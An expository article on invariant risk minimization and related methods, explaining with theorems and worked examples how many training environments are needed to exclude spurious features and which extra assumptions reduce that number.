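# How many training environments invariance-based learning needs to exclude spurious features

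## What are training environments, and what counts as excluding a spurious feature?

Invariance-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training models that keep working when the data change. Instead of pooling all the data, as ordinary training does, these methods separate it by source, such as one hospital or one family of game levels, and keep only the features whose relation to the target is the same in every source. The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because most of the cows in its training data stood on grass and most of the camels on sand. It fails on a cow at the beach. If the share of cows on grass differs between two sources but the look of a cow does not, the difference shows that the background is spurious. With many such background features, two sources may be too few, and much of the theory is about how many are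 needed.

### A two-bit example

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the input in the field's best-known test problem to two bits. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, represents the shape of a handwritten digit and disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every environment. The second bit, $X_2$, represents the digit's colour and disagrees with the label 10% of the time in the first training environment and 20% of the time in the second. In the test environment the correlation is reversed, and colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

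| Rule | Errors in environment 1 | Errors in environment 2 | Errors with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Follow the digit | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training to minimize the average loss over all the training data. With squared loss, it learns a predictor whose output always has the same sign as the colour bit. The output is about 0.89 when both bits are +1, and about −0.31 when the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1. When the colour's correlation with the label reverses, this predictor gets the sign of the label wrong 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985, almost twice that of a model that outputs zero for every input (0.5). A predictor that outputs half the digit bit has a loss of 0.375 in all three environments.

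Colour can be identified as the spurious feature only by comparing the two training environments. Among examples whose colour bit is +1, the average label is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. Among examples whose digit bit is +1, it is 0.5 in both. ERM does not use this difference because it averages over the environments.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) ran the full-size version in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, training small neural networks on images of digits coloured red or green. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% when the link between colour and label was reversed. Their invariance-based method reached 70.8% and 66.9%, where 75% is the ceiling for any model that ignores colour. The second pair of figures somewhat overstates the method's performance because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly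 by accuracy in the test environment. In a rerun with squared loss, the method still beat ERM comfortably, but choosing the settings on the training environments alone would have produced a model worse than one that always outputs zero.

### Environments, invariant features and spurious features

An environment is one of several data distributions for the same task, and $E$ is the number of environments in training. In the clinical example in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), each hospital is an environment, the inputs are patient characteristics and measurements, and the target is the outcome of treatment. Each training example is labeled with its environment, and this label is the only information the learner has beyond what ERM uses.

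How the data are divided into environments matters a good deal. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't help identify spurious correlations. Splitting on an arbitrary variable, they add, can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance. Routine shuffling also discards useful boundaries. For example, the digit images in the coloured problem came from many writers, but the dataset's makers mixed the writers' images so that the training and test sets would look alike.

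A feature, in this literature, is any function of the input and need not be a column in a table. The featurizer, written $\Phi$, turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so the whole predictor is $w\circ\Phi$. The features are invariant if the average target, given the features, is the same in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}_e(Y\mid \Phi(X)=z)=\mathbb{E}_{e'}(Y\mid \Phi(X)=z)\quad\text{for all environments } e, e'$$

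and for every value $z$ that occurs in both. Wu and colleagues ask for more, namely that the whole conditional distribution of the target match. For a two-valued label the two conditions coincide.

A spurious feature is one that helps predict the target in training but whose relation to the target can change. In an older statistical sense, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the amount of light at night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. That correlation is spurious in the older sense but stable enough to be useful, so it could well count as invariant here. Conversely, a label can itself cause a feature, which makes the correlation causal but no more reliable. For this reason, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) use "environmental" instead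 of "spurious" in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*.

The aim of all this is low worst-case risk,

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of predictor $f$ in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ includes environments from which nobody has collected data. Arjovsky and colleagues show what is at stake with a small regression. Let $X_1$ have variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ is. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 10/11 in an environment with $\sigma^2=10$ and 20/21 in one with $\sigma^2=20$. The pooled fit thus leans almost wholly on $X_2$. Now suppose that some new environment holds $X_2$ at a million. Only a predictor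 with zero weight on $X_2$ has a bounded error over all such environments.

Invariance does not guarantee low worst-case risk without further assumptions. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, give two assumptions that suffice for squared loss. First, given the invariant features, the target has the same mean and variance in every environment. Second, in at least one possible environment, the rest of the input carries no further information about the target. The best predictor on the invariant features then has the same loss in every environment, and no predictor can beat it in the environment described by the second assumption, so no predictor has a lower worst-case loss. In the two-bit problem, that environment is the one where colour disagrees with the label exactly half the time.

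### The IRM objective

The idea of invariance predates its use in machine learning. In the 1940s, econometricians such as Trygve Haavelmo called an equation autonomous if it stays the same when other equations in the system change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction, which tests which subsets of the measured variables have an invariant relation to the target. The procedure assumes that the relevant variables have been measured, which is a problem for images because no subset of pixels corresponds to an object such as a cow. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed learning the featurizer as well, and called the method invariant risk minimization (IRM). The principle is still being developed. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), by one of the inventors of IRM,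 argues for judging the truth of a language model's statements by their invariance across changes of environment rather than by their probability.

IRM is a constrained problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

The sum, taken over the set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ of training environments, is the training loss that ERM also minimizes. The constraint, which ERM lacks, requires that the same classifier $w$ be among the best in every training environment when the featurizer is held fixed. A featurizer and classifier that meet this condition form a feasible solution. In the two-bit problem with squared loss, the colour bit fails because its best multiplier is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. The digit bit passes because its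 best multiplier is 0.5 in both. A featurizer that discards the whole input also passes, so the objective needs the training loss as well as the constraint.

Each constraint contains a minimization of its own, and this makes the problem very hard to solve directly. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty, in a version they named IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\Big( R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big).$$

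Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether scaling the prediction up or down would lower the loss in environment $e$. If it would not, the penalty for that environment is zero. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much invariance counts relative to training loss. At $\lambda=0$ the method is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit it approaches IRM with linear classifiers.

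Whether the digit predictor has a lower penalised loss than a predictor that uses colour depends on $\lambda$. One such colour predictor outputs 0.7 times the colour bit, where 0.7 lies between the multipliers that minimise loss in the two environments. Its gradients are −0.07 and +0.07, so its total penalty is 0.0098 times $\lambda$. Its total training loss is 0.51, against 0.75 for the digit predictor. The digit predictor therefore has the lower penalised loss of these two only if $\lambda$ is above about 24.5.

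Arjovsky and colleagues used a gradient penalty because a more obvious one, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment, is discontinuous at the desired solution. As the featurizer shrinks a spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier enlarges its weight on that feature to compensate, and the distance penalty jumps when the feature reaches zero. The gradient penalty is smooth there, but it checks less than the original constraint does because it tests only the effect of rescaling. Kamath and colleagues found two-bit environments in which it favours a predictor that depends on colour more than the ERM predictor does.

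With a single training environment, the constraint excludes nothing, because for any featurizer the classifier that fits best in that environment satisfies it. IRM then reduces to ERM. Each further environment adds a condition, so the set of feasible solutions can only shrink or stay the same. A spurious feature counts as excluded when the feasible solution with the lowest training loss gives it no weight. A stricter standard would require that no feasible solution use the feature. Two environments are enough to meet even this standard in the two-bit family. Kamath and colleagues prove that, under the full constraint, any two different environments leave only the digit-only predictor and the one that always outputs zero. The second predictor excludes every spurious feature because it ignores its input, but a useful method must also keep the invariant features.

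### The Gaussian latent model

Counting environments for more than one spurious feature requires a model of how the data arise, and much of the theory uses the one that Rosenfeld and colleagues set out in 2020. The label $y$ is +1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the world produces two groups of hidden, or latent, features and combines them into the input:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e).$$

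The invariant features $z_c$ centre on $\mu_c$ for one class and on $-\mu_c$ for the other, with the same spread $\sigma_c$ in every environment. The spurious features $z_e$ have the same form, but their centre $\mu_e$ and spread $\sigma_e$ depend on the environment. The learner sees only $x$ and $y$. The mixing function $f$ is the same in all environments and never maps two different sets of latent features to the same input, so recovering the features is possible in principle. In the linear version, $f$ is multiplication by a fixed matrix.

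The spurious dimension, $d_s$, is the number of coordinates in $z_e$, or the number of independent directions in which the spurious features can vary. In complex data such as images, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect $d_s$ to be far larger than the number of invariant features, and $E$ to be smaller than both.

The optimal invariant predictor uses all of $z_c$ and none of $z_e$, and is the best predictor that does so. In this model it has a simple form, because the log-odds of the label are linear in the invariant features:

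$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid z_c)}{P(y=-1\mid z_c)}=\frac{2\mu_c^{\top}z_c}{\sigma_c^2}+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The most accurate predictor in any one environment, the Bayes classifier, adds the term $2\mu_e^{\top}z_e/\sigma_e^2$, which helps as long as $\mu_e$ stays the same. With one invariant and one spurious feature, $\mu_c=1$, $\mu_e=2$, both standard deviations equal to 1 and the two classes equally common, the optimal invariant predictor is right 84% of the time and the Bayes classifier 98.7%. If a new environment flips the spurious mean to −2, the invariant predictor is still right 84% of the time, but the Bayes classifier is right only 9% of the time. The invariant predictor is the one we want, but it is clearly less accurate on the training data, so comparing accuracy there will not favour it.

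Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) note in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* that, in the linear version, the optimal invariant predictor is unique but its division into featurizer and classifier is not. One can transform the features by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the classifier. Theorems about the model therefore identify a predictor, but not which internal features a trained system will have.

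Outside the Gaussian model, a single best invariant predictor may not exist. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two features that are each invariant alone but not jointly. A predictor based on the first feature has a squared loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the loss of a predictor based on the second ranges from about 0.455 to 0.5. If the second predictor's loss is near the low end of this range in all the training environments, IRM selects it, even though its worst-case loss is higher. Adding more environments of the same kind would not help. The Gaussian model rules this out by treating all the invariant features as jointly invariant.

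### Unlimited data and environment complexity

Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each training environment, as does most of the work that builds on theirs. This assumption removes any error in estimating the training distributions, so any failure must come from having too few environments or from the objective itself.

More data from the same environments does not stop ERM from relying on spurious features. Ahuja and colleagues prove, for a class of linear and polynomial models, that ERM stays biased even with infinite data when the input includes effects of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. If the relation between the whole input and the label is invariant, however, there are no spurious features to exclude, and ERM and IRM converge on the same predictor.

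Real datasets are finite, so sampling noise breaks exact invariance. Kamath and colleagues started with three two-bit environments from which IRM with linear classifiers learns the digit predictor. When they shifted the error rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, IRM returned the zero predictor, because no other predictor satisfied the constraints exactly. In practice, the constraints need some slack. Ahuja and colleagues show that with a slack of $\epsilon$ in the constraint, the number of examples IRM needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$.

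It is less settled how much data per environment is enough to treat as unlimited. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) observes that recent theoretical papers tend to assume a sufficient amount without defining it, and derives a requirement for ERM that falls to a fixed minimum as environments are added. However, the derivation uses the average training loss of classifiers fitted separately to each environment as an upper bound on that of one shared classifier, when separate fits always do at least as well as a shared one. The bound fails for two environments with opposite labels, because no shared classifier gets below 50% average error on them, however large the samples are.

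When data within each environment are unlimited, the number of environments is the only scarce quantity. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) defines environment complexity as the number of training environments a method needs to find the optimal invariant predictor. This number depends on both the method and the data model, and it can be much lower for a different method on the same data. It also assumes non-degeneracy, meaning that the environments differ in independent ways. A second hospital with the same patients and equipment as the first would not count as another environment. Chen and colleagues also consider medical diagnosis, where training data come from a few hospitals and the model is deployed in many others. They expect such problems to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

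## Why do linear methods need more environments than spurious dimensions?

In the linear version of the Gaussian latent model, IRM needs slightly more environments than there are spurious dimensions. This is because a linear spurious feature is a direction in a space of $d_s$ dimensions, and each training environment imposes one equation on that direction. With $d_s$ environments or fewer, some direction generally satisfies every equation and still helps predict the label. IRM keeps that direction because using it lowers the training loss.

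### The threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved this in 2020. They take both the mixing function and the featurizer to be linear, so the learned features have the form $Az_c+Bz_e$ for two matrices $A$ and $B$. The featurizer ignores the spurious features exactly when $B=0$. Their theorem has two parts:

- If $E>d_s$ and the environments are non-degenerate, every feasible solution whose classifier is not zero has $B=0$.
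- If $E\le d_s$ and the spurious means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, there is a feasible solution in which $B$ has rank $d_s+1-E$. Its logistic loss and its error rate are both strictly lower than those of the optimal invariant predictor.

Their corollary is that solving the IRM problem exactly returns the optimal invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious dimensions ($E>d_s$). With 100 spurious dimensions, 100 hospitals would not be enough, even with better optimization or more patients per hospital.

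### How a spurious feature passes the constraint

The second part of the theorem rests on a construction that is short enough to give in full. Take a vector $p$ of length 1 and form a single feature from the spurious ones, $s=p^\top z_e$. Given the label $y$, this feature is normal with mean $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. As with the other features in this model, the best coefficient on $s$ is twice its mean divided by its variance, or $2p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. Now suppose that $p$ satisfies

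$$p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is one number shared by all of them. The best coefficient is then $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere. The distribution of $s$ may still change from one environment to the next, but IRM compares only the best classifiers, and those agree.

We can find such a $p$ by solving $q^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2$ for all $e$, a system of $E$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns. It has a solution whenever the means are linearly independent, which requires $E\le d_s$. Dividing $q$ by its length gives $p=q/\|q\|$ and $\tilde\mu=1/\|q\|$. If $E<d_s$, many vectors $q$ solve the system, and the shortest gives the largest $\tilde\mu$.

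The invariant features can stay in the predictor. They are independent of $s$ given the label, so the log-odds simply add up:

$$\frac{2\mu_c^\top z_c}{\sigma_c^2}+2\tilde\mu\,s+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

No coefficient here depends on the environment, so the solution is feasible. It is also the best possible classifier on features that include $s$ and everything the optimal invariant predictor uses, so its training loss must be lower than that predictor's.

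The rank $d_s+1-E$ slightly overstates how much spurious information the constraint admits, because only one of those dimensions is $p$. The other $d_s-E$ are directions orthogonal to all the training means, where the feature has the same distribution for both classes. Their best coefficient is zero in every environment, so they satisfy the constraint without affecting the prediction.

### A worked example in two dimensions

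Suppose there are two spurious features and one invariant feature, all with variance 1. The invariant mean is 1, and the classes are equally common. The first two training environments have spurious means $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The equations for $p=(p_1,p_2)$ are then $2p_1=\tilde\mu$ and $p_2=\tilde\mu$, so $p=(1,2)/\sqrt5$ and $\tilde\mu=2/\sqrt5\approx0.894$. The best coefficient on $s$ is about 1.789 in both environments.

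A third environment with mean $(1,1)$ gives $p^\top\mu=3/\sqrt5\approx1.342$. The best coefficient there is 2.683, which rules $p$ out. No other direction works, because it would have to satisfy $2p_1=p_2=p_1+p_2$. The second equality gives $p_1=0$, and the first then gives $p_2=0$.

A featurizer could also blend spurious and invariant features into one output, so the argument has to cover that case too. In general, a classifier $\hat\beta$ is the best one in environment $e$ when

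$$(\sigma_c^2AA^\top+\sigma_e^2BB^\top)\hat\beta=2A\mu_c+2B\mu_e.$$

With equal variances, every term except $B\mu_e$ is the same in all environments, so $B\mu_e$ must be the same too. $B$ therefore maps the differences between the means to zero. Two of these differences are $(2,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which span the plane, so $B=0$.

The table shows the best feasible predictor as the number of training environments increases. The last column gives the predictor's accuracy when the spurious means of its training environments change sign.

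| Spurious means in training | $\tilde\mu$ | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with means reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| (2, 0), (0, 1) | 0.894 | 91.0% | 55.9% |
| (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | none | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Adding a second environment cuts the usable spurious signal by more than half, even though two environments are still too few to reach the threshold. But the two-environment solution still loses 35 points of accuracy under reversal. This failure can't be detected from the training data, because the predictor is equally accurate in both environments and the same classifier is optimal in both.

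### What the non-degeneracy conditions exclude

The first part of the theorem needs two conditions, which Rosenfeld and colleagues state in their appendix. Suppose the spurious mean of some environment is a linear combination of the other means, $\mu_e=\sum_i\alpha_i^e\mu_i$. The first condition is that

$$\sum_i\alpha_i^e\neq1.$$

The second condition concerns the ratio

$$\rho_e=\Big(\sigma_e^2-\sum_i\alpha_i^e\sigma_i^2\Big)\Big/\Big(1-\sum_i\alpha_i^e\Big),$$

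which must differ between at least two of the environments.

The first condition excludes an environment whose mean lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others. In the example, a third environment with mean $(1,0.5)$ would be halfway between the first two. It gives $p^\top\mu\approx0.894$ once more, so $p$ survives, and so it would after a thousand more environments on the same line. (Once there are more than $d_s+1$ environments, some mean is always a combination of this kind. The condition then has to be read as the proof uses it, for combinations of $d_s$ means at a time.)

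The second condition, on the variances, is more problematic. Rosenfeld and colleagues call it similarly lax and note that the parameters violating either condition have measure zero, so randomly drawn environments would almost never violate them. With exactly $d_s+1$ environments, however, the second condition never holds, because there is only one linear relation among the means and the ratio is the same whichever mean one solves for. A spurious feature can then survive if the variances are unequal. If they are all equal, the argument from differences still gives $B=0$.

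A case with one spurious feature and two environments shows how. Let the spurious feature have mean 3 and variance 2 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 1 in the second. The invariant feature is as before. A predictor with log-odds $az_c+bz_e$ is feasible when its variance is twice its mean in each environment:

$$a^2+2b^2=2(a+3b),\qquad a^2+b^2=2(a+2b).$$

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $b^2=2b$, so $b$ is 0 or 2. Setting $b=0$ gives the optimal invariant predictor ($a=2$) and the zero predictor. Setting $b=2$ allows $a=1+\sqrt5\approx3.24$. This predictor is right 98.4% of the time in the first environment and 97.1% in the second, compared with 84.1% for the invariant predictor, so IRM selects it even though $E>d_s$. When the spurious means are reversed, the selected predictor's accuracy in the two environments falls to 26% and 42%.

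The threshold is therefore $d_s+1$ environments when the variances are equal and $d_s+2$ when they differ. One extra environment hardly matters if $d_s$ is in the hundreds, but the corollary's "if and only if" needs this qualification about the variances.

The negative half of the theorem also requires the means to be linearly independent, and a deliberate choice of environments can violate this condition. If the variances are equal and the spurious features carry no information about the label in one environment, so that their mean there is zero, then $p^\top\mu_e$ must be zero in all the other environments too. No useful spurious direction is then feasible for any $d_s$. However, anyone who knows which environment has this property could train on it alone.

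### A predictor with no invariant features at all

So far, the feasible solution has added a spurious feature to the invariant ones. If that feature were weak, IRM's solution might still be close to the right one. A second theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues closes off this hope in many cases. For $E\le d_s$ and linearly independent means, it gives a feasible predictor that uses only spurious features and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

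$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}\ge\left|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right|.$$

The predictor is the one constructed above with the invariant features removed. Both sides of the first condition are signal-to-noise ratios, meaning the distance of the class mean from zero in standard deviations. It requires the surviving spurious feature to separate the classes better than all the invariant features together. The second condition only rules out very unequal class sizes, and it always holds when the classes are balanced.

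The first condition fails in the two-dimensional example because $\tilde\mu = 0.894$ is less than 1. The purely spurious predictor is right 81.4% of the time in training, slightly less often than the invariant one. Doubling the spurious means to $(4,0)$ and $(0,2)$ doubles $\tilde\mu$ to 1.789. The purely spurious predictor is then right 96.3% of the time in training, but 3.7% of the time if the means reverse.

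How often the condition holds depends on the number of environments, because each added equation lengthens the shortest $q$ or leaves it unchanged, so $\tilde\mu$ falls or stays the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues could not find a simple formula for $\tilde\mu$, so they computed it for randomly drawn means. With unit variances, it was close to $\sqrt{d_s-E}$, while the invariant signal is about $\sqrt{d_c}$, where $d_c$ is the number of invariant features. The spurious predictor therefore beats the invariant one until $E$ reaches about $d_s-d_c$, or about 90 environments with 100 spurious and 10 invariant features. The risk falls before $E$ reaches the threshold, but in high dimensions it falls late.

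### The earlier bound and its degrees of freedom

Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a sufficient number of environments when they introduced IRM in 2019. Their setting is regression. The target is a linear function of invariant latent variables plus noise, $Y=\gamma^\top Z_1+\varepsilon$, where the noise has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The input $X$ has $d$ dimensions and is a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and other variables $Z_2$, which may be correlated with $Z_1$ and with the noise in any way. For a featurizer of rank $r$, they require more than

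$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

environments in "linear general position". This means that for every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors $\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]x-\mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]$, one per environment, span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Under this assumption, a featurizer that satisfies the IRM constraint in the training environments satisfies it in all environments.

In the proof, $x$ can be read as the difference between the learned predictor and the invariant one. The vector for environment $e$ is then the correlation between the input and the learned predictor's error in that environment. A classifier is optimal on top of $\Phi$ only if its error is uncorrelated with every feature $\Phi$ outputs, so $\Phi$ must map each of these vectors to zero. But a featurizer of rank $r$ can map only a $(d-r)$-dimensional subspace to zero. If the vectors span more than $d-r$ dimensions, the learned predictor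 cannot differ from the invariant one.

The term $d/r$ comes from showing that environments are almost always in general position. The vectors depend on $x$, which has $d$ coordinates that the learner can choose. For the vectors to span only $d-r$ dimensions, $x$ must satisfy $r(E-d+r)$ independent conditions. When $E>d-r+d/r$, there are more conditions than coordinates, so no $x$ satisfies them all, except for a set of environments of measure zero.

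Arjovsky and colleagues say that each new environment in general position removes one degree of freedom from the space of invariant solutions. For squared loss, each environment restricts the feasible linear predictors to the surface of an ellipsoid, so a predictor that is feasible in every environment must lie on all the surfaces. The failure with two environments and one spurious feature occurred because two ellipses in a plane met at four points, two of them spurious. A third ellipse would in general have excluded those two.

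| Case (10 invariant and 100 spurious features) | Environments required by Arjovsky and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Input of 110 dimensions, featurizer of rank 10 | more than 111 |
| Input of 110 dimensions, featurizer of rank 1 | more than 219 |
| Input of 10,000 dimensions, featurizer of rank 10 | more than 10,990 |

The later theorem needs 101 or 102 environments in all three cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues count spurious dimensions rather than input dimensions, which matters most for inputs such as images, where a few latent features may be spread over thousands of pixels. Their bound also does not depend on the featurizer's rank. This is an advantage because, as they point out, Arjovsky and colleagues do not connect the rank to the objective, so training is not guaranteed to find a high-rank featurizer.

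Part of the improvement, though, comes from a narrower model. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the spurious part of an environment by a mean and a single variance, while the earlier theorem allows any covariances and does not need Gaussian data. Ahuja and colleagues keep the broader condition and its environment count in their finite-sample analysis of IRM.

Arjovsky and colleagues called their count pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They suspected that in those problems no featurizer could match the two environments without finding the invariant features. They may well be right about particular problems, but for the Gaussian model the lower bound shows that the number of environments needed grows in proportion to $d_s$ because of the IRM objective, not because of a weakness in the proof.

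### Other objectives with the same limit

Several methods that followed IRM require a stronger kind of invariance, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the main ones fail in much the same way when there are too few environments. The simplest case is an objective by Alexis Bellot and Mihaela van der Schaar. Its penalty is zero whenever the IRM constraint holds, so any spurious solution that is feasible for IRM also incurs no penalty under their objective.

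Risk extrapolation (REx), which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalizes differences in loss between environments. If the spurious variances are equal, the feature $s$ has the same distribution given the label in every training environment. The loss is then equal across environments, so the penalty is zero and the spurious solution beats the optimal invariant predictor at any penalty weight. The worked example is such a case, with 91.0% accuracy in both environments.

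With unequal variances, that solution no longer has equal losses. But choosing $p$ so that $p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e\tilde\mu$, with the standard deviation in place of the variance, gives a purely spurious predictor the same error rate in all the training environments. With balanced classes, this predictor beats the invariant one when the new $\tilde\mu$ exceeds $\|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that REx fails with too few environments, but they don't prove that it succeeds with more than $d_s$.

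### Calibration and the extra environment

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) arrives at nearly the same number of required environments without minimizing a loss. It studies classifiers that are calibrated in every training environment. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9, the outcome occurs 90% of the time. If the true rate among those cases is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something unstable. Calibration is linked to invariance because, for a two-valued label, the average label given the classifier's output is the same in all environments if and only if some transformation of the output makes it calibrated in all of them.

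In the Gaussian model with one variance per environment, Wald and colleagues prove that $d_s+2$ environments are enough for every calibrated linear classifier to ignore the spurious features, provided the matrix with rows $(\mu_i^\top,\sigma_i^2,1)$ has full rank. They say IRM needs one environment fewer because minimizing the loss removes one more degree of freedom. The two-ellipse case contradicts that reasoning, since minimizing the loss there selected the spurious solution. When variances differ, IRM also appears to need $d_s+2$ environments in general.

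Wald and colleagues also let each environment have its own full covariance matrix, in which case they require more than $2d_s$ environments. The doubling seems to come from their method of proof, because for almost every choice of covariance matrices, $d_s+2$ equations in the $d_s+1$ unknowns ($d_s$ spurious coefficients and one shared constant) have no solution with nonzero spurious coefficients. Chen and colleagues proved that IRM still fails below the threshold, even with richer covariances.

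Their regression result is stronger in that it also allows the features that cause the target to shift between environments. Calibration here requires the model to predict both the mean and the variance of the target correctly. With more than $\max\{d_c+2,\,d_s\}$ non-degenerate environments, where $d_c$ is the number of causal features, calibration alone forces the model to ignore the spurious features and give the causal ones their true coefficients. A constant prediction, which can be perfectly calibrated in classification, cannot be calibrated in every environment here because the average target changes between them.

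### Environments that are nearly redundant

All these theorems treat redundancy as a yes-or-no matter. Environments drawn at random are almost never exactly redundant, but they can come close, and with finite data that is nearly as bad. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how well the environments cover the spurious directions with the matrix

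$$\mathcal{F}=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue is zero if some spurious direction has the same mean in every environment. For the two environments of the worked example, the eigenvalues are 5 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, the same $p$ that IRM fails to exclude. Adding a third environment at $(1,1)$ raises the smallest eigenvalue to 0.39, but adding one at $(1,0.5)$ instead leaves it at zero.

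Zhou and colleagues conclude that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. This is true of the amount of data needed. In their model, the required sample size is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the largest difference between two environments in any single spurious coordinate, provided that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$ is at least of order $\gamma^2$. Halving $\gamma$ therefore quadruples the data required.

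But that proviso again requires more environments than spurious dimensions. With $E$ environments, $\mathcal{F}$ has rank at most $E-1$, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero unless $E\ge d_s+1$. Greater diversity cannot make up for having fewer environments, because they still could not vary in every direction. Checking $\gamma$ alone would miss this problem, since it equals 2 in the worked example with either two or three environments.

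Even with enough environments, finding the invariant direction can still be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, some with only two environments, in which an exhaustive search finds this direction from a moderate number of samples. Any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume is hard. The result depends on that assumption and concerns the worst case, so we can infer little from it about typical data.

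For typical data, the number of environments is the more immediate obstacle. In their conference talk, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that having more than $d_s$ environments "seems unachievable in practice". They thought that, without stronger assumptions, the number needed would probably have to grow in proportion to $d_s$, but that with the right assumptions $\sqrt{d_s}$ or even $\log d_s$ environments might be enough.

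## Which extra assumptions bring the number down?

Methods can exclude spurious features with as few as two environments if they assume that the invariant features have the same distribution within each class in every environment. The Gaussian latent model already makes this assumption, because $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ do not depend on the environment. IRM makes little use of it, because it checks only whether the best classifier stays the same across environments, which gives it one equation per environment.

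The data from one environment provide a mean and a covariance matrix for each class. If the input has 110 dimensions, the mean consists of 110 numbers, and the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together, contains 6,105 distinct numbers. If the invariant features have the same class mean and covariance in every environment, any difference in these statistics between environments must come from the spurious features. The difference between two means is a single vector, so it exposes one spurious direction, while the difference between two covariance matrices can expose all of them at once.

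Wang and colleagues built two methods on this idea in 2022 and called the approach invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR). *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extended ISR to more than two classes and to regression. Iterative feature matching (IFM), by Chen and colleagues, also compares covariances, but in several rounds. All the counts below assume a linear mixing function and unlimited data in each environment.

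| Method | What must hold | Statistic compared | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | The label depends on the invariant features in the same way everywhere | Best classifier | $d_s+1$, or $d_s+2$ if variances differ |
| ISR-Mean | Invariant class means are fixed; spurious ones move in every direction | Class means | $d_s+1$ |
| ISR-Cov | Invariant class covariances are fixed; the spurious variance changes in every direction | Class covariances | 2 |
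| ISR-Multiclass | As for ISR-Mean, but the spurious means of the $k$ classes move differently | Means of $k$ classes | $\lceil d_s/k\rceil+1$ |
| ISR-Regression | The overall mean of the invariant features is fixed | Overall means | $d_s+1$ |
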